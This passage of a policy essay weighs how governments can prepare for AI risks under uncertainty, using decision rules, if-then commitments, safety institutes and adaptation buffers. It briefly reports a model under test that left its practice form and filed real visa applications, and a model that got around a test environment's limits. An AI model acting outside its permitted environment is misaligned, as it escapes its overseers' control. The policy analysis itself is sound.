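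Two rules from the dispute over precaution, maximin and minimax regret, need no probabilities. Maximin compares the policies' worst outcomes, and minimax regret compares how far each policy could fall short of the best choice in hindsight. The table applies both rules to the invented numbers. Under the policy of monitoring first, a quarter of the damage is assumed to occur before detection.

| Policy | Loss if the threat is not real | Loss if real, slow case | Largest regret, slow case | Loss if real, fast case | Largest regret, fast case |
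|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1,000 | 855 | 1,000 | 765 |
| Capacity alone | 5 | 505 | 360 | 955 | 720 |
| Restriction alone | 40 | 240 | 95 | 240 | 40 |
| Both | 45 | 145 | 45 | 235 | 45 |
| Monitoring first | 5 | 245 | 100 | 425 | 190 |

Maximin selects the two policies together in each case, because the combination has the lowest worst-case losses, 145 and 235. Minimax regret also selects the combination in the slow case. In the fast case it selects restriction alone, because the maximum regret from restricting is the 40 spent if the threat proves false. Monitoring first would have the smallest maximum regret only if less than about 11 percent of the damage occurred before detection in the slow case, or about 5 percent in the fast case.

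Neither rule's recommendation would change if the threat had only a one-in-a-million chance of being real. The restriction would then cost 40 to avert an expected loss of 0.0008. Both rules therefore need a plausibility threshold, and setting one requires at least a rough judgement about probability.

Robust decision-making uses rough judgements about probability without relying on a single estimate. According to RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, analysts run a model under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions to see how each plan performs. They then look for conditions shared by the futures in which a plan fails. *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses* (Lempert and Collins, 2007) compares three versions of this approach with expected utility and the precautionary principle, for systems that may change abruptly at an unknown point.

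Twenty futures are enough to illustrate the method. They combine five values of *p* (1, 5, 10, 20 and 40 percent) with two values for the share of damage that capacity averts (50 and 5 percent) and two for the share that occurs before detection (10 and 50 percent). Each policy's expected loss is then compared with that of the best policy in the same future.

| Policy | Futures in which it is within 10 of the best | Largest shortfall |
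|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 of 20 | 323 |
| Capacity alone | 5 of 20 | 265 |
| Restriction alone | 4 of 20 | 43 |
| Both | 7 of 20 | 39 |
| Monitoring first | 17 of 20 | 129 |

Monitoring first is close to the best policy in 17 futures. It fails in three others, all of which combine a probability of at least 20 percent with slow detection, and the worst failure is in the fast case. A government could therefore monitor first but agree to restrict at once if new evidence raised the probability above some level while detection was still slow.

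A more cautious government might prefer to adopt both policies from the start. Its average shortfall would rise from 13 to about 20, but its largest shortfall would fall from 129 to 39. In *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?*, McInerney, Lempert and Keller (2012) treat robustness as this kind of trade-off, giving up a little expected performance for a much better worst case.

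The comparison depends heavily on which futures are included. Adding ten more with *p* above 40 percent would weaken the case for monitoring first, and adding ten with *p* below 1 percent would strengthen it. Robust decision-making shows officials which disagreements about probabilities would change the decision, though it does not settle them.

### The case for robust AI policy

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) recommends this approach for AI. Mengesha argues that plans that depend on a forecast can fail because people may not agree on the forecast and do nothing, or may agree on one that turns out to be wrong. Current safety policies focus on prevention inside each company and leave everyone else's response largely unplanned.

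His paper contains no simulation or estimated probabilities, so it doesn't show that one policy is more robust than another. He concedes that the calculation still favors prevention for threats to human survival. The invented model illustrates why, because each policy's benefit depends on *p* multiplied by the damage. If the damage were a million instead of a thousand, adopting the restriction as well as building capacity would be worthwhile in the slow case at any probability above 0.01 percent.

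Mengesha mainly claims that the next unit of effort may still do more good if it goes to preparation. He is right in the slow case. Once the restriction is in place, spending 5 on capacity averts another 100*p*, or 20*p* per unit spent. Once capacity is in place, spending 40 on the restriction averts another 400*p*, or 10*p* per unit. The restriction does better in the fast case, averting 19*p* per unit compared with 2*p* for capacity. His argument is therefore much stronger for repairable software attacks than for a pandemic.

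He would improve coordination with a registry of if-then commitments, rules fixed in advance that require a specific measure once a trigger is met. A public authority would describe scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's computers but fails to improve itself. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file plans stating what they would do, what would trigger it and which resources they had set aside. The authority would check the plans for gaps and conflicts. A company might post a bond that it would lose if it failed to act when its trigger was met.

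People who disagree about *p* could still file such plans, because they would only be stating what they would do if certain evidence appeared. In the invented model, the restriction starts as soon as the monitors confirm the threat, but in practice officials may argue for weeks about whose job it is to act. Agreeing in advance would also reduce that delay. Mengesha accepts that organisations may file plans they have neither the means nor the intention to carry out, so the registry would need regular exercises to be useful.

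### Delays, shared failures and unequal costs

The model assumes that capacity works as soon as the government pays for it. In practice, there is a lead time between deciding to build a capacity and being able to use it. If there is a 40 percent chance that the harm comes before the capacity is ready, capacity in the slow case averts 30 percent of the damage on average instead of 50. Capacity alone is then best only between about 1.7 and 7 percent, restriction alone from there to about 8.3 percent, and both together above that.

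The two policies may also fail together, because the harm that gets past a restriction may come from unusually skilled attackers, whom defenders are also least able to stop. In the model, capacity halves whatever damage the restriction leaves. In the worst case, it would instead do nothing about the remaining 200, and adding it to the restriction would waste 5. In the best case, it would prevent all the remaining damage. A government that wants both policies to protect it should look for defences that don't depend on the same companies, officials or information as its restriction.

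Monitors can also raise false alarms. If they flagged one in four harmless threats as real, the expected loss from needless restrictions at *p* = 10 percent would be 0.9 × 0.25 × 40 = 9. The loss from waiting in the slow case would then be 28 + 40*w*, and waiting would do better than the immediate policies only if *w* were below about 68 percent.

The model adds up costs regardless of who bears them. Taxpayers might fund the capacity, while the restriction burdens developers, small firms and patients who would have benefited from a withheld model. If a legislature gave those burdens double weight because the people who bear them did nothing wrong, the restriction would cost 80, and adding it to capacity would be worthwhile only above 20 percent in the slow case. If the legislature instead gave double weight to the victims of the threat, that threshold would be 5 percent.

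Mengesha expects too little investment in preparation, even where everyone would gain from it, because a few organisations bear the costs while the benefits are spread across society. He cites climate-game experiments in which players stopped contributing when they didn't know the catastrophic threshold, although they would all have preferred to cooperate. In the invented model, society should pay for capacity once *p* exceeds 1 percent. A company that would suffer only a tenth of the damage gains 50*p* from the same capacity, so if it considered only its own losses, it would not pay the 5 until *p* exceeded 10 percent.

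## Preparing governments to regulate before they need to

Companies that count only their own losses will prepare too little, and they cannot make some preparations at all. Only a government can order every developer to report what its models can do, or enforce a rule on a developer that objects to it. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, propose that governments build this response capacity now and decide later whether to use it. Until then, governments would avoid restrictive rules but invest heavily in expert staff, information and legal authority.

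### Four assumptions

The argument needs four assumptions:

1. Within ten years, AI may bring about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Winter and Bullock call such AI "transformative".
2. Nobody knows what these systems will be able to do, what good and harm they will bring, or how society should handle them.
3. A technology that powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will need some government oversight.
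4. A government needs years to build institutions that can provide this oversight.

Winter and Bullock don't defend the assumption about timing, but their argument requires only a real possibility that it is true. In a shorter version of the argument, Bullock (2026) extends the period to about 15 years and says that even a small chance is enough.

Winter and Bullock defend their assumption about oversight against libertarians who want governments only to enforce existing laws. They argue that hardly anyone would let private buyers acquire nuclear weapons, and that transformative AI might matter as much to armies as nuclear fission did. This supports some oversight of transformative AI if it arrives, but it has little bearing on today's models, which is why they would wait before restricting anything.

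They oppose writing strict rules yet because of uncertainty. In 1992 Congress regulated home taping, and personal computers made the law mostly obsolete almost immediately. They think the government's hands-off treatment of the early internet has held up better. Two examples are not enough to show that waiting is better, and the thalidomide case is evidence for restricting in advance.

The argument depends mostly on lead times. A government has to recruit scarce experts, set up secure ways to test models and share the results, and draft powers that are lawful and adaptable. Suppose this takes three years and officials get one year's warning of a serious danger. If they start only when warned, the danger will arrive two years before they are ready. They may then do nothing, or they may ban far more than necessary because they can't tell dangerous models from harmless ones. Winter and Bullock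 expect unprepared governments to regulate more harshly and less competently, which gives AI companies a reason to want a capable regulator.

Institutions also tend to misjudge fast growth. For over a decade the International Energy Agency kept predicting that solar power's growth would level off or fall, while the industry grew roughly 25 percent a year. At that rate an industry doubles in about three years, so an agency that took three years to build would face twice the activity its founders had planned for.

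Winter and Bullock give no measured lead times for an AI agency, and at least one government moved faster than they suggest. Britain founded what is now its AI Security Institute in November 2023, and by June 2024 the institute was testing an unreleased Anthropic model. A government can evidently form a testing team quickly if it funds one. Legal authority usually takes longer because a legislature has to approve it.

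### What the government would build

Most of the proposed measures give officials information. Reporting rules require developers to send details to an agency that keeps them confidential, while transparency rules require them to publish less sensitive information, which outside researchers can check. Winter and Bullock want both. They would have the federal government collect the confidential reports because states generally lack the means to handle them securely. Auditors would then check whether each company's safety plan is adequate and whether the company follows it.

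Employees are another source of information. California's SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to assess or manage such risks. A federal bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect people at any AI company who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, even if nobody has broken a law. Protecting such reports matters because dangerous conduct may be legal. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown software flaws, and Winter and Bullock think a company could probably have legally released a similar model to the public without warning.

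Governments would also test models themselves and pay independent organisations to do the same. They need experts for both jobs, and Winter and Bullock propose that they hire more than current work requires, so that some are available in a crisis. Governments could also keep a reserve of private-sector specialists who have agreed to help in an emergency.

Flexible definitions are meant to keep rules from going out of date. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run for its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. The legislature would have had to pass a new law to change the threshold, whereas an agency with authority over the definition could have updated it much sooner.

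Two more measures prevent a government from losing choices it already has. If a foreign power steals a model's parameters, the model's home government can no longer decide who uses it, so Winter and Bullock want detailed security standards that companies must meet to win federal contracts. They also oppose a federal ban on state AI laws unless federal rules replace them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in 2025 to remove such a ban from a larger bill. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so the ban would have been hard to undo.

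### Costs to companies and taxpayers

Winter and Bullock claim that these measures would impose only "negligible burdens" on AI companies. Their best example is a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and the government later abandoned. They say it would have required about five companies to email the Commerce Department once every few months. OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to the details but did not object to the idea.

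The companies would have reported the results of safety tests and their protections against theft. Running those tests and making sure the report is accurate costs more than sending the email. Large developers already do much of this work and can afford to do more. Anthropic's shares were worth around 1.3 trillion dollars in late November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Even if the rules cost it 100 million dollars a year, that would be less than one ten-thousandth of its value.

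The claim that the cost is negligible is weaker for small developers, especially under flexible definitions. If an agency keeps lowering its threshold as training gets cheaper, it will eventually regulate companies that spend 6 million dollars on a training run. A fixed compliance cost of 300,000 dollars would be trivial for Anthropic but would add 5 percent to the cost of that run. An agency could exempt small companies, but it would then miss some of the capable models that the flexible definition was meant to catch. Winter and Bullock also concede that audits are more burdensome than reports and that reporting rules could become onerous. They don't estimate how much money or staff time compliance would take, so their claim is plausible for a few very large companies but unproven for the rest.

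They make a bolder claim about public money, that governments should spend an almost unlimited amount because even a 5 percent chance of some benefit would justify a measure's cost a thousand times over. This does not follow unless the benefit is large enough. For example, a programme might cost 10 billion dollars and have a 5 percent chance of lowering the probability of a 10-trillion-dollar disaster by one percentage point. The expected benefit is 0.05 × 0.01 × 10 trillion, or 5 billion dollars, which is half the cost. If success would lower the probability by ten points instead, the expected benefit would be 50 billion dollars. The programme would then be well worth funding, but it would return five times its cost rather than a thousand.

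A government also can't tell which measure to fund just from knowing that the stakes are enormous. Backups for hospitals and vaccine factories might improve the same transition, and an engineer working on one project isn't available for another. Winter and Bullock are sceptical when advocates of precaution appeal to a possible catastrophe because, they argue, restrictions might not reduce the danger and AI's benefits might be just as vast. Public spending deserves the same scrutiny, although it doesn't slow anyone's research.

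A much more modest claim would justify spending more than the United States does now. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) that the American institute for testing AI gets 10 million dollars a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Matching Britain would cost roughly 70 million dollars more each year, which would be worthwhile if it lowered the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar loss by one in 14,000.

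### Overuse, legitimacy and abuse

Regulators with new capacity may look for reasons to use it. Winter and Bullock acknowledge this risk but think it short-sighted to prevent bad regulation by keeping regulators incompetent. They rely on elected officials to supervise the agencies, and point out that most of their measures provide information and staff, not power to forbid anything. This answers the concern well for testing and hiring, but less well for flexible definitions, because an agency that decides what counts as a frontier model also decides who has to obey the rules.

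Supervision by elected officials can also expose a regulator to political pressure. One reader replied to Bullock that a Supreme Court ruling in June 2026 had ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the main regulators of technology companies, and that this makes it hard to build an expert staff. A regulator whose leaders the president can fire at will might act too readily against a company the president dislikes and too slowly against one he favours.

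Another objection is that letting agencies change rules quickly could weaken democratic legitimacy. American agencies normally publish a proposed rule and invite comments before adopting it. If a law lets them skip that step, they can keep up with the technology, but the public loses a chance to object. The fixed threshold in SB 1047 also had a democratic purpose, since legislators probably added it to assure small companies that the law would not reach them. Winter and Bullock would limit how much authority agencies receive and let legislators oversee its use. They add that an unprepared government may do something far less democratic in a panic. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, has predicted that the US government will take over development of the most advanced AI in a project like the Manhattan Project.

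The most serious objection is that a government might use its capacity to entrench itself or punish opponents. For this reason, Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their proposal. Such powers were long central to writing on AI governance, because a president would have to act fast against an engineered pandemic or an AI system that had escaped control. But Winter and Bullock cite the dispute between the Department of War and Anthropic as a warning. In their view, the government appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish a company for a lawful position in a contract negotiation. It took or threatened steps that a government might need in a real emergency, such as excluding Anthropic from defence supply chains and forcing it to change a model.

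Winter and Bullock think this problem has no complete solution. One partial remedy they suggest is a law that bars officials from using AI systems that would carry out illegal orders.

Without emergency powers, a government might learn that a model is dangerous and have no suitable way to stop its release. It would probably turn to older laws such as the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress wrote to direct industry in wartime. A narrow emergency power might be safer than having none or relying on such laws. For example, a law could let an official publish the reasons for concern and then suspend the release of one named model for 30 days. The suspension could be appealed in court and renewed only with the legislature's consent. An official could still abuse this power, but the abuse would be public and would last no more than 30 days unless the legislature agreed to extend it.

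Some writers would leave most oversight to private bodies that compete to certify AI companies. Winter and Bullock like the idea but note that its main proponents still want a competent government office to license the certifiers. Winter and Bullock also urge people who favour strict rules to support their plan, because a moratorium has no realistic chance of becoming law soon. That is sensible advice if capacity makes later restrictions easier, but a legislature might instead fund an institute and decide that nothing more is needed.

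### Who decides that the moment has come

The plan postpones the hardest decision. Governments are to regulate once the need is clear, but people who disagree about AI now will probably disagree about when that point has come. Bullock admits he can't promise that they will agree. Without some rule for deciding, governments may wait until it is too late to act.

The usual proposal is if-then commitments, under which protections Y must be in place if an AI model has capability X, because people with different forecasts can accept them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) credits Holden Karnofsky with formalising these commitments, and Mengesha proposes collecting them in a public registry.

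Anthropic acted on such a rule in May 2025. Its policy set a threshold for how much a model could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and required stronger protections for any model that reached it. When the company tested Claude Opus 4, it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached the threshold. Anthropic therefore tightened security around the model's parameters and made it harder for users to get forbidden answers before releasing the model.

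The outcome depended on the words "clearly rule out". Suppose 30 novices plan a laboratory procedure using only a web search, and 30 others use an AI model. Three people in the search group succeed, compared with eight in the model group. The difference is 17 percentage points, but with groups this small the true effect could plausibly be anything from no help to about 36 points. A rule that requires protections only when the danger is proved would not require them here, but a rule that requires them unless testers can rule out the danger would. Any government that writes a trigger has to specify what happens when the result is unclear, or officials will argue about it when they have the least time.

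Governments also have to decide in advance who judges whether a result meets the trigger. A developer knows its model best but loses money if the trigger is met. A government institute has less at stake, though it may depend on the developer for access. Politicians have the authority but not the expertise. One workable division would require the institute to publish its finding by a fixed date. A minister would then have to impose the agreed measure within days or explain publicly why not.

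### Anthropic's pause pledge

The rule of May 2025 let Anthropic release its product. Pausing development would have been a much greater burden. The company's original 2023 policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, stated that it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, dropped that commitment.

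According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic cited collective action problems. If one company stops and its rivals continue, it loses customers and influence, and the dangerous models still get built. The person who led the rewrite explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy and had warned in earlier versions that it might if other developers did not make similar commitments. The post accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

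The policy director of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually and nobody would react. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi thought that Anthropic now relied on arguments that it judged reasonable itself, but preferred that it retreat openly rather than silently. The new policy does include public risk reports. According to Anthropic, a trust that helps govern the company has been able to request outside reviews of these reports since April, and must approve the reviewers.

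In November 2026, nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic paused general releases of new advanced models and postponed the early training of its next model by six weeks. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said that no particular safety problem had prompted the delay. The company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA*. This shows that a company can pause without a pledge, but outsiders cannot predict or insist on such a pause.

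A single reversal does not prove that if-then commitments are useless. Anthropic kept the less burdensome commitment and abandoned the one that would have put it at a disadvantage. Other companies have not always kept even easy promises. Zhang and colleagues report that eight of the 20 companies that agreed in Seoul in 2024 to publish safety policies had failed to do so. A law could remove much of Anthropic's reason for retreating, because it would also bind the company's domestic rivals. California and New York have gone partway by requiring large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, although each developer writes its own. A trigger in a statute would be harder to drop than one in a company policy, but it would also be harder to correct if legislators chose the wrong threshold, and foreign competitors would still be free to ignore it.

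### Emergency plans in China and the United States

China has built AI into an emergency system that it already uses for earthquakes and epidemics. Its Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases: preventing and preparing for emergencies, watching for early signs of trouble, containing harm and rescuing people, and rebuilding. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents among the dangers that need monitoring and prevention. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued guidelines that apply the four phases to generative AI, sort incidents into ten categories and rank them at four levels of severity.

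The guidelines are not binding, and Zhang and colleagues judge that Chinese rules mainly address illegal content and security problems, not catastrophes. To fill that gap, they propose requiring developers to set capability thresholds and decide in advance what to do at each one, which would strengthen the first two phases. The government has since given more attention to systems that escape control. A May 2026 policy requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by AI agents, and officials are drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*. PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that a third version of the country's AI safety framework followed in September.

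In early 2026 the AI agent OpenClaw spread through Chinese technology companies and local governments. Central regulators soon restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies because they worried about data security. They could act quickly because they already had authority over those organisations, which supports Winter and Bullock on the value of preparation. China also illustrates their fear of abuse, since the same government makes developers of public chatbots register their models and show that they uphold "core socialist values".

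The United States has no comparable plan for AI, but it has one for cyberattacks. Under the National Cyber Incident Response Plan of 2016, the FBI leads the investigation, the Department of Homeland Security helps the victims, and the intelligence agencies supply information about the attacker. The government scores each incident on a common scale:

| Level | Name | Expected effect on public safety, national security or the economy |
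|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | None worth acting on, or not yet confirmed |
| 1 | Low | Unlikely |
| 2 | Medium | Possible |
| 3 | High | Likely and demonstrable |
| 4 | Severe | Likely and significant |
| 5 | Emergency | Imminent threat to lives, essential services on a wide scale or the stability of the government |

An incident at level 3 or above counts as "significant", and the agencies form a joint group to coordinate the response. This is an if-then commitment the government already uses. It works for cyberattacks because officials can usually estimate the damage.

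The scale suits AI less well because it measures harm and not loss of control. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The department processed none of them, so the incident would score 0 or 1. But it showed that a model would leave its test and act on a live government system, which a regulator would want to know before a more capable model did the same. An AI plan therefore needs a second scale for how far a system exceeded its limits, so that regulators don't respond only after people have been hurt.

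### The institutes that would supply the evidence

If a trigger is based on capabilities, somebody has to measure them. In the United States, this is the job of the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small division of the Commerce Department until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It assesses the safety of new models, which companies share with it voluntarily, and it helped write the incident practices of October 2026.

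CAISSI might have to advise on an emergency, but it is in poor condition. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that CAISSI had lost staff, had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear the White House could alter or suppress findings, while others hope the connection will bring CAISSI more influence and money.

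CAISSI's budget of 10 million dollars a year severely limits how many experts it can hire. If each costs 250,000 dollars a year including overheads, it can employ at most 40, and fewer once it has paid for computing. Bullock mentions that Meta has offered individual researchers pay packages of at least 1 billion dollars, which is a century or more of CAISSI's budget.

The British AI Security Institute is the stronger of the two. Winter and Bullock put its funding at roughly ten times CAISSI's, slightly above the Associated Press's figure, and report that two successive governments have judged its success partly by whether it hires researchers from leading AI companies. It tests models before their release, sometimes jointly with CAISSI, and its work also covers Chinese models. In August 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around the limits of one of the institute's test environments, according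 to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. But the institute is a research body, not a regulator, so it can warn ministers about a model but cannot stop its release. Winter and Bullock think even Britain spends far less than it should.

Either institute would need to grow if governments made testing compulsory. In November 2026 Amodei called for mandatory tests by government agencies or independent organisations. He separately called for stronger risk assessments that include models companies use only internally. A law requiring the tests would take effect with too few people to carry them out unless hiring had already started.

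### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced a federal task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* lists the other members as the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the government's personnel office and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, the Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the federal government's role, so its report should appear in February 2027.

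Within days the Force announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Hoefer recounts that it put Michael in charge of designing a process for receiving the disclosures only later, at its first formal meeting. The government demanded information before arranging who would collect it and how, which is a small example of the lead-time problem. The Justice Department has since created its own task force to coordinate prosecutions involving AI and act as the department's contact with the Force, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

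The Force has more political authority than CAISSI, but that does not by itself give it technical staff. The head of the personnel office is a member, which could help with hiring. A lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the choice of Clayton and Michael treats AI safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection and civil rights. Secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to judge whether the Force had acted too early or too late.

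On 3 December members of the Force met companies that had signed the White House's voluntary accord on AI. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by then. These deadlines are easy to check, but the companies choose and pay the auditors, and the announced terms don't require a company to hold back a model if an auditor finds it unsafe.

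## Temporary restrictions that give defenders time

An audit that finds a model unsafe would be more useful if the company then held the model back while hospitals, software firms and health agencies prepared for it. The delay could give them months to prepare, but it would not remove the danger, because another developer would probably build a similar model before long. Even Kapoor and Narayanan accept limiting access for this purpose. The benefit depends on how long the delay lasts and what defenders do during it.

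### How an adaptation buffer arises and shrinks

An adaptation buffer is the time between the first demonstration of an AI capability and its wide availability. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, proposes making the most of this time instead of trying to keep dangerous capabilities permanently in few hands.

The buffer exists because only a few companies can afford the rising cost of training the best model, but the cost of matching any given level of performance falls quickly, as it did for GPT-3. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster today can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

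This makes some restrictions much easier to sustain than others. A government can limit who builds the largest clusters, because those will stay enormous and expensive. But it can't indefinitely keep people from getting AI with a fixed ability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox, because, as Bernardi and colleagues also warn, enforcement would eventually have to reach private individuals.

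She would use the buffer for large defensive projects. In cybersecurity, governments could help the operators of critical infrastructure rework their defences, and software firms could use the newest models to build protective tools before attackers have anything as good. For biology, she suggests mostly familiar measures, such as DNA screening, protective equipment and surveillance, along with treatments that work against many pathogens. She calls the list a sketch because she is not an expert in either field.

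A buffer lasts longer if developers delay the release of open-weight models that match the frontier, or if researchers forecast a dangerous ability earlier so that defenders can start sooner. Toner thinks the buffer for one ability had already begun when OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

Defenders could have almost no buffer if someone discovers a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Faster AI development also shortens the buffer. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If open-weight developers sped up equally, a four-month lag would shrink to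 two months, but a hospital would still need just as long to replace its software.

Toner limits her argument to misuse by people. She is much less confident that societies can adapt to AI systems that escape human control, and she doubts that the approach would work if several new threats arrived within a few years.

### A four-month lag and a six-month defence

Suppose that on 1 January a frontier model proves able to break into a common type of hospital software. Only the model's developer and a few vetted testers can use it. Open-weight models trail the frontier by four months, so anyone can download an equally capable model on 1 May. Hospitals need six months to install a defence. If they start at once, they finish on 1 July and are exposed for two months.

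Now suppose a restriction delays the open-weight model by two months, to 1 July. The table gives the length of exposure for three starting dates.

| When hospitals start work | Exposure without the delay | Exposure with the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January, when the ability first appears | 2 months | None |
| 1 March | 4 months | 2 months |
| The day the open-weight model appears | 6 months | 6 months |

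If hospitals start on 1 January, the delay removes the whole gap. If they wait until attackers have the model, the delay only moves the start of their six months of exposure from May to July. The delay also achieves nothing if it makes hospitals feel safe enough to start in March instead of January, because they are then exposed for two months, as they would have been without it.

In general, let *s* be the number of months before defenders start, *d* the time they need, *L* the normal lag and *r* the extra delay. The exposure in months is

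max(0, *s* + *d* − *L* − *r*).

Starting a month earlier therefore helps as much as a month of restriction, and nobody loses access to the model. A forecast that let hospitals begin in November would have closed the gap without any restriction. By the same formula, restriction is useful only up to a point, since a third month would not help any hospital that had started on time.

Hospitals don't all finish on the same day. If 6,000 of them install the defence at a steady 1,000 a month from January, 2,000 are still unprotected on 1 May, and the last finishes two months later. This leaves about 2,000 hospital-months of exposure after 1 May. If they all wait until May to begin, the total is 18,000. Starting on time prevents 16,000 of those hospital-months, and the two-month delay prevents the other 2,000.

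The example assumes that someone can create the delay. A government can require a domestic company to wait before publishing a model, but it can't require a foreign company to do so. Holding back the frontier model itself may slow imitators somewhat, because many train their models on the outputs of better ones, a method called distillation.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Estimates of the real lag differ. In October 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI put it at about three months on average, using an index that combines many benchmarks. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives a considerably longer figure, with American frontier companies rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models, but not all their models are open, so his figure is only a rough guide to the open-weight lag. Amodei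 also has an interest in the answer, since a larger lead makes a slowdown look safer.

The two figures may both be right for their dates. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) suggests that Chinese companies have started to fall behind because Anthropic and OpenAI made distillation harder. This is an outsider's guess, though it fits Anthropic's public position. According to the programmer Willison, the company has called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation while saying it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

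Average benchmark scores can also understate or overstate the lag. An open-weight model may match a frontier model on average and still be much worse at hacking, or it may be better at hacking than its average suggests. Defenders need to know the lag for the ability they fear. If the hospitals in the example started immediately, they would finish in time with a lag of six months or more, but a lag of three months would leave them exposed for three months.

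### Early access to Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a staged release that gave defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview before the public. The model found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. The first partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million worth of use.

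Some repairs followed quickly. The maintainers of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, fixed a 27-year-old flaw. Mozilla reported that one new version of its Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws that the model had found. But finding flaws had become much faster than repairing them. When Anthropic announced the project, it said that more than 99 percent of the flaws it had found were still unpatched.

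The choice of partners was sensible, because a fix by Microsoft or the Linux developers can protect millions of computers whose owners would never have examined them. But the partners did not include most of the organisations that have to install the fix, such as small hospitals, and software that nobody maintains gets no fix.

According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up a significant part of a lead of several months by doing so. Defenders outside the company could use only part of that time because Glasswing did not begin until April.

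OpenAI restricted the cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra instead of withholding the whole model, so ordinary customers lose much less. In September 2026 it classed the model as its first to reach the "Critical" level of cyber ability in its safety policy. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers received the full cyber functions. OpenAI plans to widen access through a programme called Daybreak.

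However, the testers still have to find the flaws, and the software's owners have to develop and install fixes, before a refusal does any lasting good. Meanwhile, the model refuses a security engineer at a hospital outside the group just as it refuses a criminal, and the criminal may try harder to trick it into answering. Both schemes also stop being useful once an open-weight model can do the same work, so the companies need to admit more defenders well before then.

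### The letter and the September essay

Limited release slows the spread of a model that already exists. Since the summer of 2026, people inside the AI companies have also proposed slowing the development of new models. On 28 July they published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Over 1,200 employees had signed it when Nolan (2026) wrote *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and Willison later counted 1,324 signatures. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed.

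The signatories of the open letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Their request is for response capacity, much like Winter and Bullock's, except that the capacity is the ability to restrict. The modest request probably made the letter easier to sign, and The Decoder notes that its signatories disagree with one another.

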